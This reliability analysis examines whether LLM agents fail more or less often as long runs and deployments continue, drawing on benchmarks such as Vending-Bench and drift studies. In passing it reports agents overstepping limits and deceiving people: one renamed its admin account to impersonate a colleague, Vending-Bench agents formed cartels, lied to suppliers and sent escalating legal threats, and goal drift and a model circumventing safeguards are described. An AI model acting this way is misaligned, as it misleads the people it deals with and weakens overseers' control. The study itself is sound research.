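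Hou and colleagues leave the cause of the cliff open. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, which decides how much each earlier token counts, until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. Errors built up in a similar way in the Patriot battery's clock. Raju and Netrapalli use this idea to derive a formula with two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. The formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. This gives the threshold idea some support, but several mechanisms can produce similar curves of success against task size.

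### Three kinds of error in the same run

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard directly over 20 runs of Qwen3-8B without reasoning. In each run, the model processed 400 short records, one per message. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding. Serval scored these parts separately at every step and computed a hazard for each part.

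The three parts behaved differently:

- **The counter:** the model made no errors in 8,000 steps.
- **Copying and adding:** the hazard stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although the data can't rule out that errors roughly doubled after step 200.
- **Recognising duplicates:** the hazard rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The same model on a second machine gave almost the same figures.

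The later steps were harder, so a rise of this size isn't necessarily wear-out. Serval repeated codes 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after they first appeared, so a 300-step gap was possible only after step 300. For gaps of 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second, so it was no worse at the same task. The late errors came partly from the long gaps. After step 200, the model missed 20 of the 80 repeats with a gap of 150 steps.

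The rest were false alarms, where the model reported a new code as a duplicate. It did this once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. By then its context was longer and contained more codes to confuse with the new one. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes from the effect of the passage of time.

The model that had counted perfectly lost count in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. In another test, Serval changed one of the model's own answers so that the count was 10 too high. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with the last correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

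Qwen3-8B is a small model, so its error rates are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026. The experiment is more useful for showing what combined scores can hide. A researcher who had recorded only whether each line was correct would have missed that the parts had different hazards.

### Does success fall faster than a constant hazard predicts?

Agents that use tools and files are harder to score step by step. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) scored whole tasks and their subtasks instead. It ran 10 open models through 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were grouped into four classes by how long they would take a person. Average success was 76.3% in the shortest class and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% in the next three, in order of increasing length.

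The paper concludes that reliability decays "super-linearly", faster than it would with a constant chance of failure per step. The calculation assumes that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many. Qwen3 30B, for example, passed 75.8% of short tasks. With a constant chance of failure per step, it would have passed 0.758 to the power 4, or 33%, of long ones, but it passed 22%.

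But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. The assumed ratios are also small for classes this wide. Going by the midpoints of the classes, medium tasks take people 7 times as long as short ones, and long tasks 30 times as long. The table averages the predictions for the ten models. It extends the first set of ratios to the longest class with a ratio of 8, and the second with a length of 120 minutes, the shortest in that class.

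| Human time | Actual success | Constant hazard, lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 | Constant hazard, lengths by human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 62% | 32% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 51% | 46% | 6% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52% | 29% | 2% or less |

With the ratios that Khanal and colleagues assumed, agents do slightly worse than predicted on the medium tasks and slightly better on the long ones. When task length is measured in human time, success falls much more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. As with METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this.

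The small rise at the end, from 50.5% to 52.1%, is within the margin of error. As with the flat stretch in METR's results, the levelling off is probably due to the choice of tasks, since the longest ones may involve a different kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for subtasks, and from the shortest class of tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25.

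Khanal and colleagues' counts of early failures are closer to evidence about risk within a run. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest ones without completing the first subtask, which is normally the easiest. It failed about a third of the longest tasks, so roughly three quarters of those failures came before it had completed any subtask. The researchers see this as a sign that agents persist in their mistakes. It also suggests that long tasks are riskier from the start, which would violate the prefix assumption. But an agent may spend many steps on the first subtask, so these failures may not come early in the run.

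The test's own limits may add late failures. The harness stops a run that uses too many tokens, repeats the same tool call or reaches a maximum number of steps. The paper gives this maximum as 50 in one place and 70 in another. A step limit makes the hazard rise suddenly even if the agent is working as well as before.

Making tasks longer under controlled conditions avoids some of these problems. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* using HORIZON, a benchmark covering websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting more necessary steps or by joining several independent tasks, and measured length as the fewest actions needed to complete the resulting task. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

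As the tasks got longer, success dropped and more of the failures came from bad planning and forgotten instructions. An AI model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a trial set of 40 runs. A longer task gives an agent more to plan and remember, so this shift could occur whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises. Joining independent tasks into one run would be a cleaner test. If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing all of them should equal the product of their separate success rates, apart from the effect of the extra work of switching between them.

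### Early faults and late symptoms

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It opened the chat system as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions, so the mistake came within about the first sixth.

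*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together. For each run, the researchers recorded where the error entered, how it spread and where it became visible. In the 88 runs from the main data set, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

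In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool detected a problem. The agents usually responded by trying again or changing the plan, but they never fully removed the error. Often the new plan kept the false belief behind the old one. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated the error.

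The study has no successful runs, so it can't show how many runs were still at risk at each point, and the early errors don't establish that the hazard starts high and then falls. If errors entered at a constant rate, every error was fatal and half of all runs succeeded, the median error in the failed runs would come 0.42 of the way through. For a constant rate to give the study's median of 0.18, about 98% of runs would have to fail. The early median therefore suggests a falling rate if the agents succeeded reasonably often.

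Measuring position as a fraction of the run also makes errors look earlier. If an agent makes a fatal mistake at step 18 of a task that should take 20 steps, then repeats itself until step 100, the mistake appears 18% of the way through the run. The symptom appears late partly because the study places it where the agent gives its wrong final answer or where the run ends.

The sample includes only failed runs, so it also excludes runs in which the agents fully repaired their only serious error and went on to succeed. The finding that no response removed the error therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents recover in general.

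An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the study does not report how often human annotators agreed with each other. Claude's choice of the decisive mistake was within one step of existing human labels in 59% of runs, but in only 45% of the longer ones. Claude placed the mistake earlier than the human labels did in 37 of the 88 runs, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption. An annotator who knows that a run failed may also see early warning signs that would have looked harmless at the time.

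Outside events, rather than the agents, caused some failures. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the data, the model provider's content filter stopped the system's coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A longer run gives such outside events more chances to happen.

### How delayed failures can look like wear-out

The gap between an error and its symptom can change how the hazard changes over a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error) or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good and a probability r of recovering. These rates are illustrative rather than measured.

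Take r = 0 first. The chance that a run is still clean after n steps is 0.97^n, and the chance that it is contaminated but still going is 1.5 × (0.97^n − 0.95^n). Only contaminated runs can fail, so the hazard at the next step is 5% times their share of the surviving runs:

h = 0.05 × contaminated / (clean + contaminated)

No runs are contaminated at the start, so the hazard is zero. The hazard then rises towards 3% because contaminated runs accumulate, approaching 60% of the surviving runs. The table compares this case with one where the recovery probability is 0.25 per step.

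| Steps completed | Hazard at next step, r = 0 | Survival, r = 0 | Hazard at next step, r = 0.25 | Survival, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 95% | 0.5% | 97% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 82% | 0.5% | 92% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 43% | 0.5% | 81% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 11% | 0.5% | 64% |

Without recovery, this agent appears to wear out, but only because its errors take time to cause failure. It is as likely to make an error at step 1 as at step 90, and every error is equally dangerous. A Weibull curve fitted to its survival rates at 5 and 10 steps would have a k of about 2, while one fitted at 50 and 100 steps would have a k of about 1.4, so the estimate depends on which task lengths researchers test.

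Recovery lowers the hazard and changes how it develops over a run. With r = 0.25, agents repair most errors before they cause a failure. The hazard levels off within about ten steps at just under 0.5%, and 64% of runs survive to 100 steps, compared with 11% without recovery. In Serval's experiment, the counter behaved as if r were 0 after the planted error, and the reminders raised r almost to 1.

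Suppose now that agents without recovery can make errors only in the first 10 steps, perhaps while reading the instructions and making a plan. By step 10, about 26% of runs are contaminated. If each contaminated run still has a 5% chance of failing per step, the hazard peaks at 1.1% and then falls to about 0.2% by step 50, as the contaminated runs drop out. But if only a final check exposes the errors, all the contaminated runs fail at the last step. The hazard measured from visible failures is then zero until it jumps at that step, although every error came in the first 10 steps.

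In practice the rates probably depend on what has already happened in the run. Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely in runs contaminated by earlier errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a result from the programming agent SWE-agent: GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% after a failed edit. Differences in task difficulty could also explain this gap, since harder tasks make both the first failed edit and later ones more likely.

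### Which shape does each study support?

The studies measure length differently, and only Serval reports the hazard itself. In the table, "rising" and "falling" are the most natural readings of the results.

| Study | What counts as length | Shape | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, smaller models without reasoning | Turns | Rising | Later sums are harder |
| Sinha and colleagues, models above 200 billion parameters | Turns with a correct record | Nearly constant up to turn 100 | One artificial task |
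| Hou and colleagues | Total length of the answer | Rising | Errors not located within the answer |
| Raju and Netrapalli | Size of a repetitive task | Rising, if errors build up to a threshold | The threshold is inferred from overall accuracy |
| Serval, duplicates | Steps | Rising | Later duplicates are harder |
| Serval, copying and adding | Steps | Roughly constant | One small model |
| Khanal and colleagues | Human time | Falling | Different tasks at each length |
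| HORIZON | Fewest necessary actions | None in particular | Longer tasks require more planning |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues, origin of the error | Fraction of the run | Falling | No successful runs |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues, visible failure | Fraction of the run | Rising | Symptom placed late by definition |

The evidence for a rising hazard comes mainly from repetitive tasks in which a single wrong answer counts as failure. An agent that writes and tests software can often notice and repair a mistake, so its hazard may level off, as in the model with recovery. Zhao's repeated-run analysis also points to a rising hazard for strong agents, but it measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, so the step-by-step experiments don't confirm its result. These experiments are also short compared with deployments that last for days or weeks, where errors have much longer to accumulate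 in an agent's files and notes.

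## Do agents wear out over days or weeks of operation?

Agents could wear out over a long deployment, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In a simulated business, agents ran for widely different lengths of time before breaking down, and many broke down within the first few days. Models drift from their instructions and usual manner in long conversations, but much of the drift can happen early and then level off. Longer runs would have more incidents even if the failure rate were constant, so a higher count would not show that agents wear out.

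### What could age

A model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training, don't change while an agent runs. The model is as likely to give a particular reply to the same text on day 30 as on day 1. If an agent wears out, the cause must therefore be in the text the model receives or in the world it acts on. Software ages in a similar way, through changes in its memory and files while its code stays the same.

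The most obvious change in the text is that it gradually fills the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a proposed mechanism called attention decay, in which the original instructions lose influence because they compete with more and more later text. When the context is nearly full, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Each summary leaves things out, and because later summaries are based partly on earlier ones, the omissions can accumulate.

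Agents also keep notes in memory files, which outlast the context and can go out of date. They leave clutter in their environment, such as half-finished files and altered settings. For example, the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" never changed the name back. Finally, circumstances can change so that the instructions no longer fit, as when a supplier closes or customers start wanting something else.

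Restarting an agent with an empty context fixes only some of this:

| What ages | How it could cause failures | Does a restart clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions compete with more text | Yes |
| Summaries | Details go missing | Only if the new run doesn't begin from the summary |
| Memory files | Old notes are no longer true | No |
| Environment | Leftover files and settings get in the way | Only if someone resets the environment too |
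| Outside world | Instructions no longer fit | No |

Restarting an agent also carries a risk. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that, in current frameworks, an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested how long agents could keep a simple business going. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. None of its jobs is hard: it has to find suppliers, order products by email, set prices, collect the takings and write instructions for a second agent, which stocks the machine.

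Nine models did five runs each. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The simulated months tested an agent's ability to keep track of a long history, but most runs took only 5 to 10 hours of real time, so they didn't expose the agent to months of real change. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 at a time, so most of the 25 million must be the same text, which the model read again at every step.

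Backlund and Petersson recorded when each agent stopped selling anything and when its 30,000-token memory filled up. These are averages over a model's runs:

| Model | Simulated days until sales stopped | Share of the run | Simulated days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82% | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80% | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73% | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50% | 50 |
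| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 56% | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 44% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 16% | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 13% | 32 |

The averages in this table combine very different runs, so they should not be read as the ages at which models wear out. Four of the five Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed within a few days without making a sale, and the fifth did well. Three of the GPT-4o mini runs also failed early. The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run lasted about 18 days, far below the model's average. Five runs per model are too few to draw a hazard curve, but the pattern looks more like infant mortality with some later failures than like wear-out at a typical age.

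The breakdowns usually began when an agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods often came later that day, so the agent's attempt to stock the machine failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet agent announced that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent started typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

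If an agent is equally likely to make the delivery mistake on every order, the hazard per order is constant, and an agent that orders more often will break down after fewer days. If an agent that handles its first delivery correctly is more likely to handle the next one correctly, the hazard falls.

Sales sometimes resumed after they had stopped. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the products had arrived, and started selling again. That agent hadn't failed at message 245 if failure means a mistake from which the run never recovers.

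### Did a full context cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day a model's memory filled and the day its sales stopped. They concluded that a growing context could not fully explain why sales stopped.

The correlation is based on only nine averages, and it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped 86 days before its memory was full. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that full contexts cause breakdowns, because an agent that uses fewer messages per simulated day takes more days to fill its memory and more days to do almost anything else, including break down.

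The size of the gaps is more convincing, because Sonnet's sales continued for an average of 51 days after its context stopped growing. Growth alone therefore can't explain why they stopped. Forgetting might explain it, since an agent starts to lose its oldest messages once its memory is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after that point. Backlund and Petersson's other test counts against this explanation. They gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger memories, even though an agent with a larger memory forgets less. That test used only one small model, with five runs per setting.

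### Newer simulations and real businesses

The original test used models that are now old. Its successor, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In *MerchantBench*, where agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, the best agent ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

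These agents earn much less than people can, but a final balance doesn't show whether they wore out. An agent that trades badly all year can finish with the same balance as one that trades well for six months and then collapses. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar benchmark with several sites, makes the related point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Daily balances from each run would be far more useful for studying whether agents get worse over time.

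Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in company offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm, a shop in San Francisco and several radio stations. Agents had run some of these businesses for months. He says running the office machines went badly at first, became workable about six months later, and eventually seemed too easy.

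It is hard to learn about ageing from a single deployment such as the café. The café lost money over a few months under Gemini, and Andon Labs then handed it to GPT, which seemed to do better. But Gemini had run it during its opening publicity, when demand was unusual, so the two models faced different conditions. GPT also made an error that more experience would not fix. When staff at Andon Labs asked about the opening hours, it replied that they were ideal because the café had no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at those times. A restarted agent with the same sales records could easily make the same mistake.

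One incident shows that a failure can happen but not how often, which Petersson calls the N = 1 problem. After a Gemini agent at a radio station agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches, Andon Labs copied the station's history into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though with only 25 trials each, their true rates could be as high as about 11%.

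Those are failures per request. To convert them to failures per hour, we would also need to know how often listeners make such requests. If a station became more popular and received more of them, its failures per hour would rise even if the agent's response to each request never changed.

### Failing at the task and doing harm

Playing the song is a different kind of failure from running out of stock. Harm and task failure can each occur without the other. Petersson reports that agents in *Vending-Bench* formed price cartels and lied to suppliers about rival offers, which can raise their profits. The two kinds of failure have separate hazard rates, so one can rise while the other falls.

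They also affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each have a constant 0.1% chance per hour of doing something seriously harmful while they are working. The first has a half-life of 4 hours, so on a 40-hour task it works for less than 6 hours on average before it fails and stops. About 0.6% of its runs will include a harmful action. The second agent is better and always works the full 40 hours, so 3.9% of its runs will include one. The better agent is more likely to do harm during a run only because it works for longer.

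This calculation assumes that a run ends when the task fails, but in *Vending-Bench* runs often continued after that. In one run, a Claude 3.5 Haiku agent wrongly thought a supplier had cheated it and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. This misconduct came after the task had failed, so stopping the agent when its sales stopped would have prevented most of it.

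### Drift in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. OpenAI was describing a rising hazard of harm, but gave no rates by conversation length. It later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A single percentage doesn't show whether reliability still declines over a conversation.

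Researchers have measured several kinds of drift, usually over far fewer turns than a long deployment would have. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The model drifted far from its usual assistant character in conversations about philosophy or a user's emotional problems, but only slightly in those about coding and writing. The subject must have mattered a good deal, because the number of turns was similar.

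Arike, Donoway and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of age itself in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with a stated goal, such as reducing emissions. In one experiment, the agents first had to pursue profit, then return to the original goal for ten steps. The longer they had pursued profit, the less fully they returned to the original goal. All the agents faced the same final task, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

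But the older agents had both a longer context and more examples of their own profit-seeking trades to imitate, which is close to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with planted errors. An equally long history of trades that served the original goal might not have had the same effect. A more forceful statement of the original goal also significantly reduced drift in a separate 30-step experiment, where agents received emails and news that pushed them towards the competing goal. With the stronger statement, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. The models are from 2024, and the experiment measured how far they drifted, not when each first broke its instructions.

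### Does drift keep growing?

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer histories. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents and compared models on one of them, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points in that session, they copied the context and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, so the session itself was not affected. A model would typically say it had no preferences in a fresh chat, but after part of a real session it might name Python and explain why.

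An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. Of the 23 models tested on this session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after real history than after meaningless text of the same length. The drop was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Compaction neither reliably removed it nor made it worse, but one short reminder of how the assistant should behave restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured.

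This is some evidence against gradual wear-out. But the contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, so each copy could contain only a small part of such a session, and the experiment can't show what happens at hundreds of thousands of tokens. Having a favourite programming language is also harmless. When Ding and colleagues had models continue the same coding task, those with the real history made more accurate tool calls, probably because they knew more about the task. In chats without tools, the same history made models break formatting rules and write longer answers, so a longer history can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another.

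*Drift No More?* (2025) proposes that a model's drift from the user's instructions levels off. At each turn, some forces push the model away from the instructions and others pull it back, until the two balance. If the chance of a harmful action at each turn depends on how far the model has drifted, that chance would rise during the early turns and then stay constant. Someone who tested only the early turns could wrongly conclude that agents keep wearing out.

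### When do agents first give in?

To estimate a hazard, researchers must record when each run first breaks its instructions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* did this in the game where models try to go 20 simulated minutes without eating a marshmallow. Across 84,540 runs of eight models, the model ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. So the hazard averaged about 0.7% per minute after the first minute, roughly a ninth of the initial risk.

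The researchers fitted a hazard model in which each minute has its own baseline odds of eating and each factor multiplies those odds by the same amount in every minute. Telling a model to act as a child multiplied the odds by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. Without these assigned characters, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. The shape of the pooled hazard therefore comes partly from mixing runs with different risks, as happens when easy and hard tasks are pooled.

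When runs failed in the first few minutes, the most common reason models gave was a craving for the sweet (42.6%). For failures in the last few minutes, 19.7% of the reasons mentioned fatigue or boredom. The researchers don't think that anything inside the models had worn out. People describe waiting in this way, and models learn from what people write. An agent's complaint that it is tired is therefore poor evidence of wear-out, and only the hazard shows whether late minutes are riskier. In this game, the hazard rose late for Devstral-Small-2505, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for most of the other models.

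### Why incident counts need hours at risk

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed in an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. The company paused access, added training, tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It says that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which would be true even if every hour were equally risky. It also says that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which suggests that later hours are riskier.

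OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many hours the model ran, so we can't tell from its account how much each effect contributed. At a constant hazard of 0.2% per hour, about 0.2% of 1-hour runs, 2% of 10-hour runs and 18% of 100-hour runs would have an incident. A company that moved from short runs to long ones would therefore see many more incidents per run even if its agents didn't age.

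To measure the effect of age, an operator has to divide incidents at each age by the hours that agents spent at that age without an earlier incident. Here is an invented log for 1,000 runs, most of them short:

| Time since the run began | Hours at risk | First incidents | Hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1 to 10 hours | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 10 to 100 hours | 6,000 | 18 | 0.3% |

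The hazard fell by more than two thirds, even though nearly half of the incidents happened after hour 10. Somebody who saw only the incident reports might wrongly conclude that agents become more dangerous the longer they run. The log also has to include runs that finish without an incident, because their hours count towards the total at risk.

How much a period without incidents reveals about the hazard also depends on how many hours the model ran. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. If the model ran for 1,000 hours in that time, seeing no incidents would be consistent with a hazard of up to about 0.3% per hour. If it ran for 100,000 hours, the limit would be about 0.003% per hour.

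Even a complete log can be misleading if the long runs differ from the short ones. Operators may give their longest jobs to their best agents or stop runs that look suspicious, either of which would make the hazard seem to fall. They may also watch long runs more closely and find more of the incidents in them, which would make the hazard seem to rise. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by copying one deployment at several ages and giving each copy the same tests, much as Andon Labs did with the radio request and Ding and colleagues did with their coding sessions.

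## When does it pay to screen a run early, restart it or keep watching it?

Screening runs early helps if the failure rate falls over the course of a run, and restarting them helps if it rises. If the rate is constant, neither improves a run's prospects. Engineers derived these rules for machines, and the rules apply to agents only when the risk of failure depends on how long the run has lasted. In tests on coding agents, early warning signs mostly identified hard tasks and were of little use for telling which runs were going wrong. Restarts helped most when the new run could use the old run's work.

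### The rules for machines

Suppose a unit has run for a hours without failing. Its chance of lasting another u hours is

S(a + u) / S(a) = exp(−[H(a + u) − H(a)])

Burn-in helps if a unit that has survived it is more likely to last another u hours than a new unit is to last its first u hours, which has probability S(u). This happens when the total hazard over the u hours after burn-in is smaller than the total over the first u hours of life. If the hazard always falls, burn-in helps for any length of burn-in and any length of job. If the hazard always rises, burn-in never helps, and if the hazard is constant, burn-in makes no difference because the two totals are equal.

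With a bathtub curve, the best burn-in depends on the length of the job. An extra minute of burn-in removes a minute of risk from the start of the job and adds one at the end. Burn-in should stop once the hazard at the start of the job has fallen to the hazard at its end. A job long enough to reach the wear-out phase needs a shorter burn-in than a brief one.

*Burn-In* (Block and Savits, 1997) surveys research, much of it on mixtures of weak and strong units. *To Burn-In, or Not to Burn-In* (Suhir, 2019) links the value of burn-in to how much the units differ. The overall failure rate initially falls at a speed equal to the variance of the units' failure rates. In the earlier example, tasks with half-lives of 1 and 8 hours have failure rates of 0.69 and 0.09 per hour. The variance of these rates is about 0.09, so the pooled failure rate initially falls by about 0.09 per hour for each hour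 of age. If all the units had the same constant failure rate, the variance would be zero and there would be no weak units for burn-in to remove.

Planned replacement follows the opposite rule. In 1960, Richard Barlow and Larry Hunter worked out when it pays to replace a unit that still works. If a planned replacement costs c and a failure costs a larger amount C, keeping a unit for one more hour at age T adds an expected cost of about (C − c) × h(T), where h(T) is the failure rate at that age. Waiting is cheaper as long as this added cost is below the policy's average cost per hour.

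With a constant hazard λ, the average cost per hour is at least λC, because units fail at rate λ however often the owner replaces them. Keeping a working unit for another hour adds only λ(C − c), which is less than that average, so the owner should never replace it before it fails. A falling hazard makes the case for waiting even stronger, because an old unit is less likely to fail than a new one. Early replacement can lower the average cost only if the hazard rises. Barlow and Frank Proschan later included these results in a general theory of maintenance.

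### What can an operator screen?

Unlike chips from the same factory, which can differ, copies of a model have identical weights, so by Suhir's criterion the variance between them is zero. An operator therefore can't improve a fleet of agents by testing 100 copies and keeping the best 90.

Runs differ because a model's output varies, and one run may begin with a worse plan than another. Set-ups differ too, and a ten-minute trial job would reveal an expired password or a missing program that the agent needs. Screening set-ups is the closest thing to factory burn-in, because one repair helps every later run. Tasks also differ, and a failed first attempt may be a reason to give the task to a person or another model.

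Screening a run wastes less time than burning in a chip, because the agent's first hour is part of the job, while a chip in an oven produces nothing. But a chip that has failed stops working, whereas an agent that has made a fatal mistake often carries on. Letting a run continue for an hour therefore screens out failures only if a person or program can tell at the end of the hour whether the run has failed.

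### What an early check can gain

Suppose an operator checks every run at a set time, stops those that look bad and restarts them from scratch. Let S be the chance of completing the whole job and F the share of runs that have failed by the time of the check. The operator stops a share v of the failed runs and a share f of the healthy ones.

Every run that would have succeeded is healthy at the check, so the runs that the operator leaves alone contribute S × (1 − f). The stopped runs are a share Fv + (1 − F)f of the total, and each gets a new chance S. Adding the two gives

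success with the check = S × [1 + F × (v − f)]

The gain from screening runs early depends on how many have already failed when the check happens and on how much more often the check stops failed runs than healthy ones. A check that stops both equally often does not change the success rate and wastes the work done in the healthy runs it stops.

Even a perfect check (v = 1, f = 0) gains little if it comes before most failures. These are the results for an 8-hour job and an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours:

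| | No check | Perfect check at hour 1 | Perfect check at hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6 | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| k = 1 | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| k = 2 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

A check after one hour can catch more failures if the hazard falls over time, because 26% of runs have failed by then, compared with only 4% if it rises (k = 2). A check at hour 4 catches more failures than the earlier one under every hazard shape, but by then a failed run may have wasted almost four hours. The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic if the task itself caused the failure.

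Restarting a healthy run from scratch never raises the chance of finishing the job, even if the failure rate rises over time. In an eight-hour task, a run that has reached hour 4 only has to get through the last four hours, while its replacement has to get through all eight. Restarting such a run can help only if the new run can continue from the work already done.

### Restarting every hour

Suppose it does, and the handover gives the new run everything it needs and nothing harmful. Suppose also that the hazard depends only on how long the current run has lasted, so it returns to its starting value at each restart. An 8-hour job with hourly restarts is then eight 1-hour jobs in a row, and the agent must succeed at all of them.

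| Restart interval | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35% | 25% | 6% |
| Every 4 hours | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Every 2 hours | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| Every hour | 9% | 25% | 71% |

Splitting the job into n equal parts multiplies the cumulative hazard by n^(1 − k). With eight parts and k = 0.6, the hazard is 2.3 times as high, because the agent goes through the riskiest period, at the start of a run, eight times. If k = 2, it falls to one eighth, because each run ends before the failure rate has risen far. All three agents have the same success rate when they restart every 4 hours, because they are equally reliable only for runs of that length.

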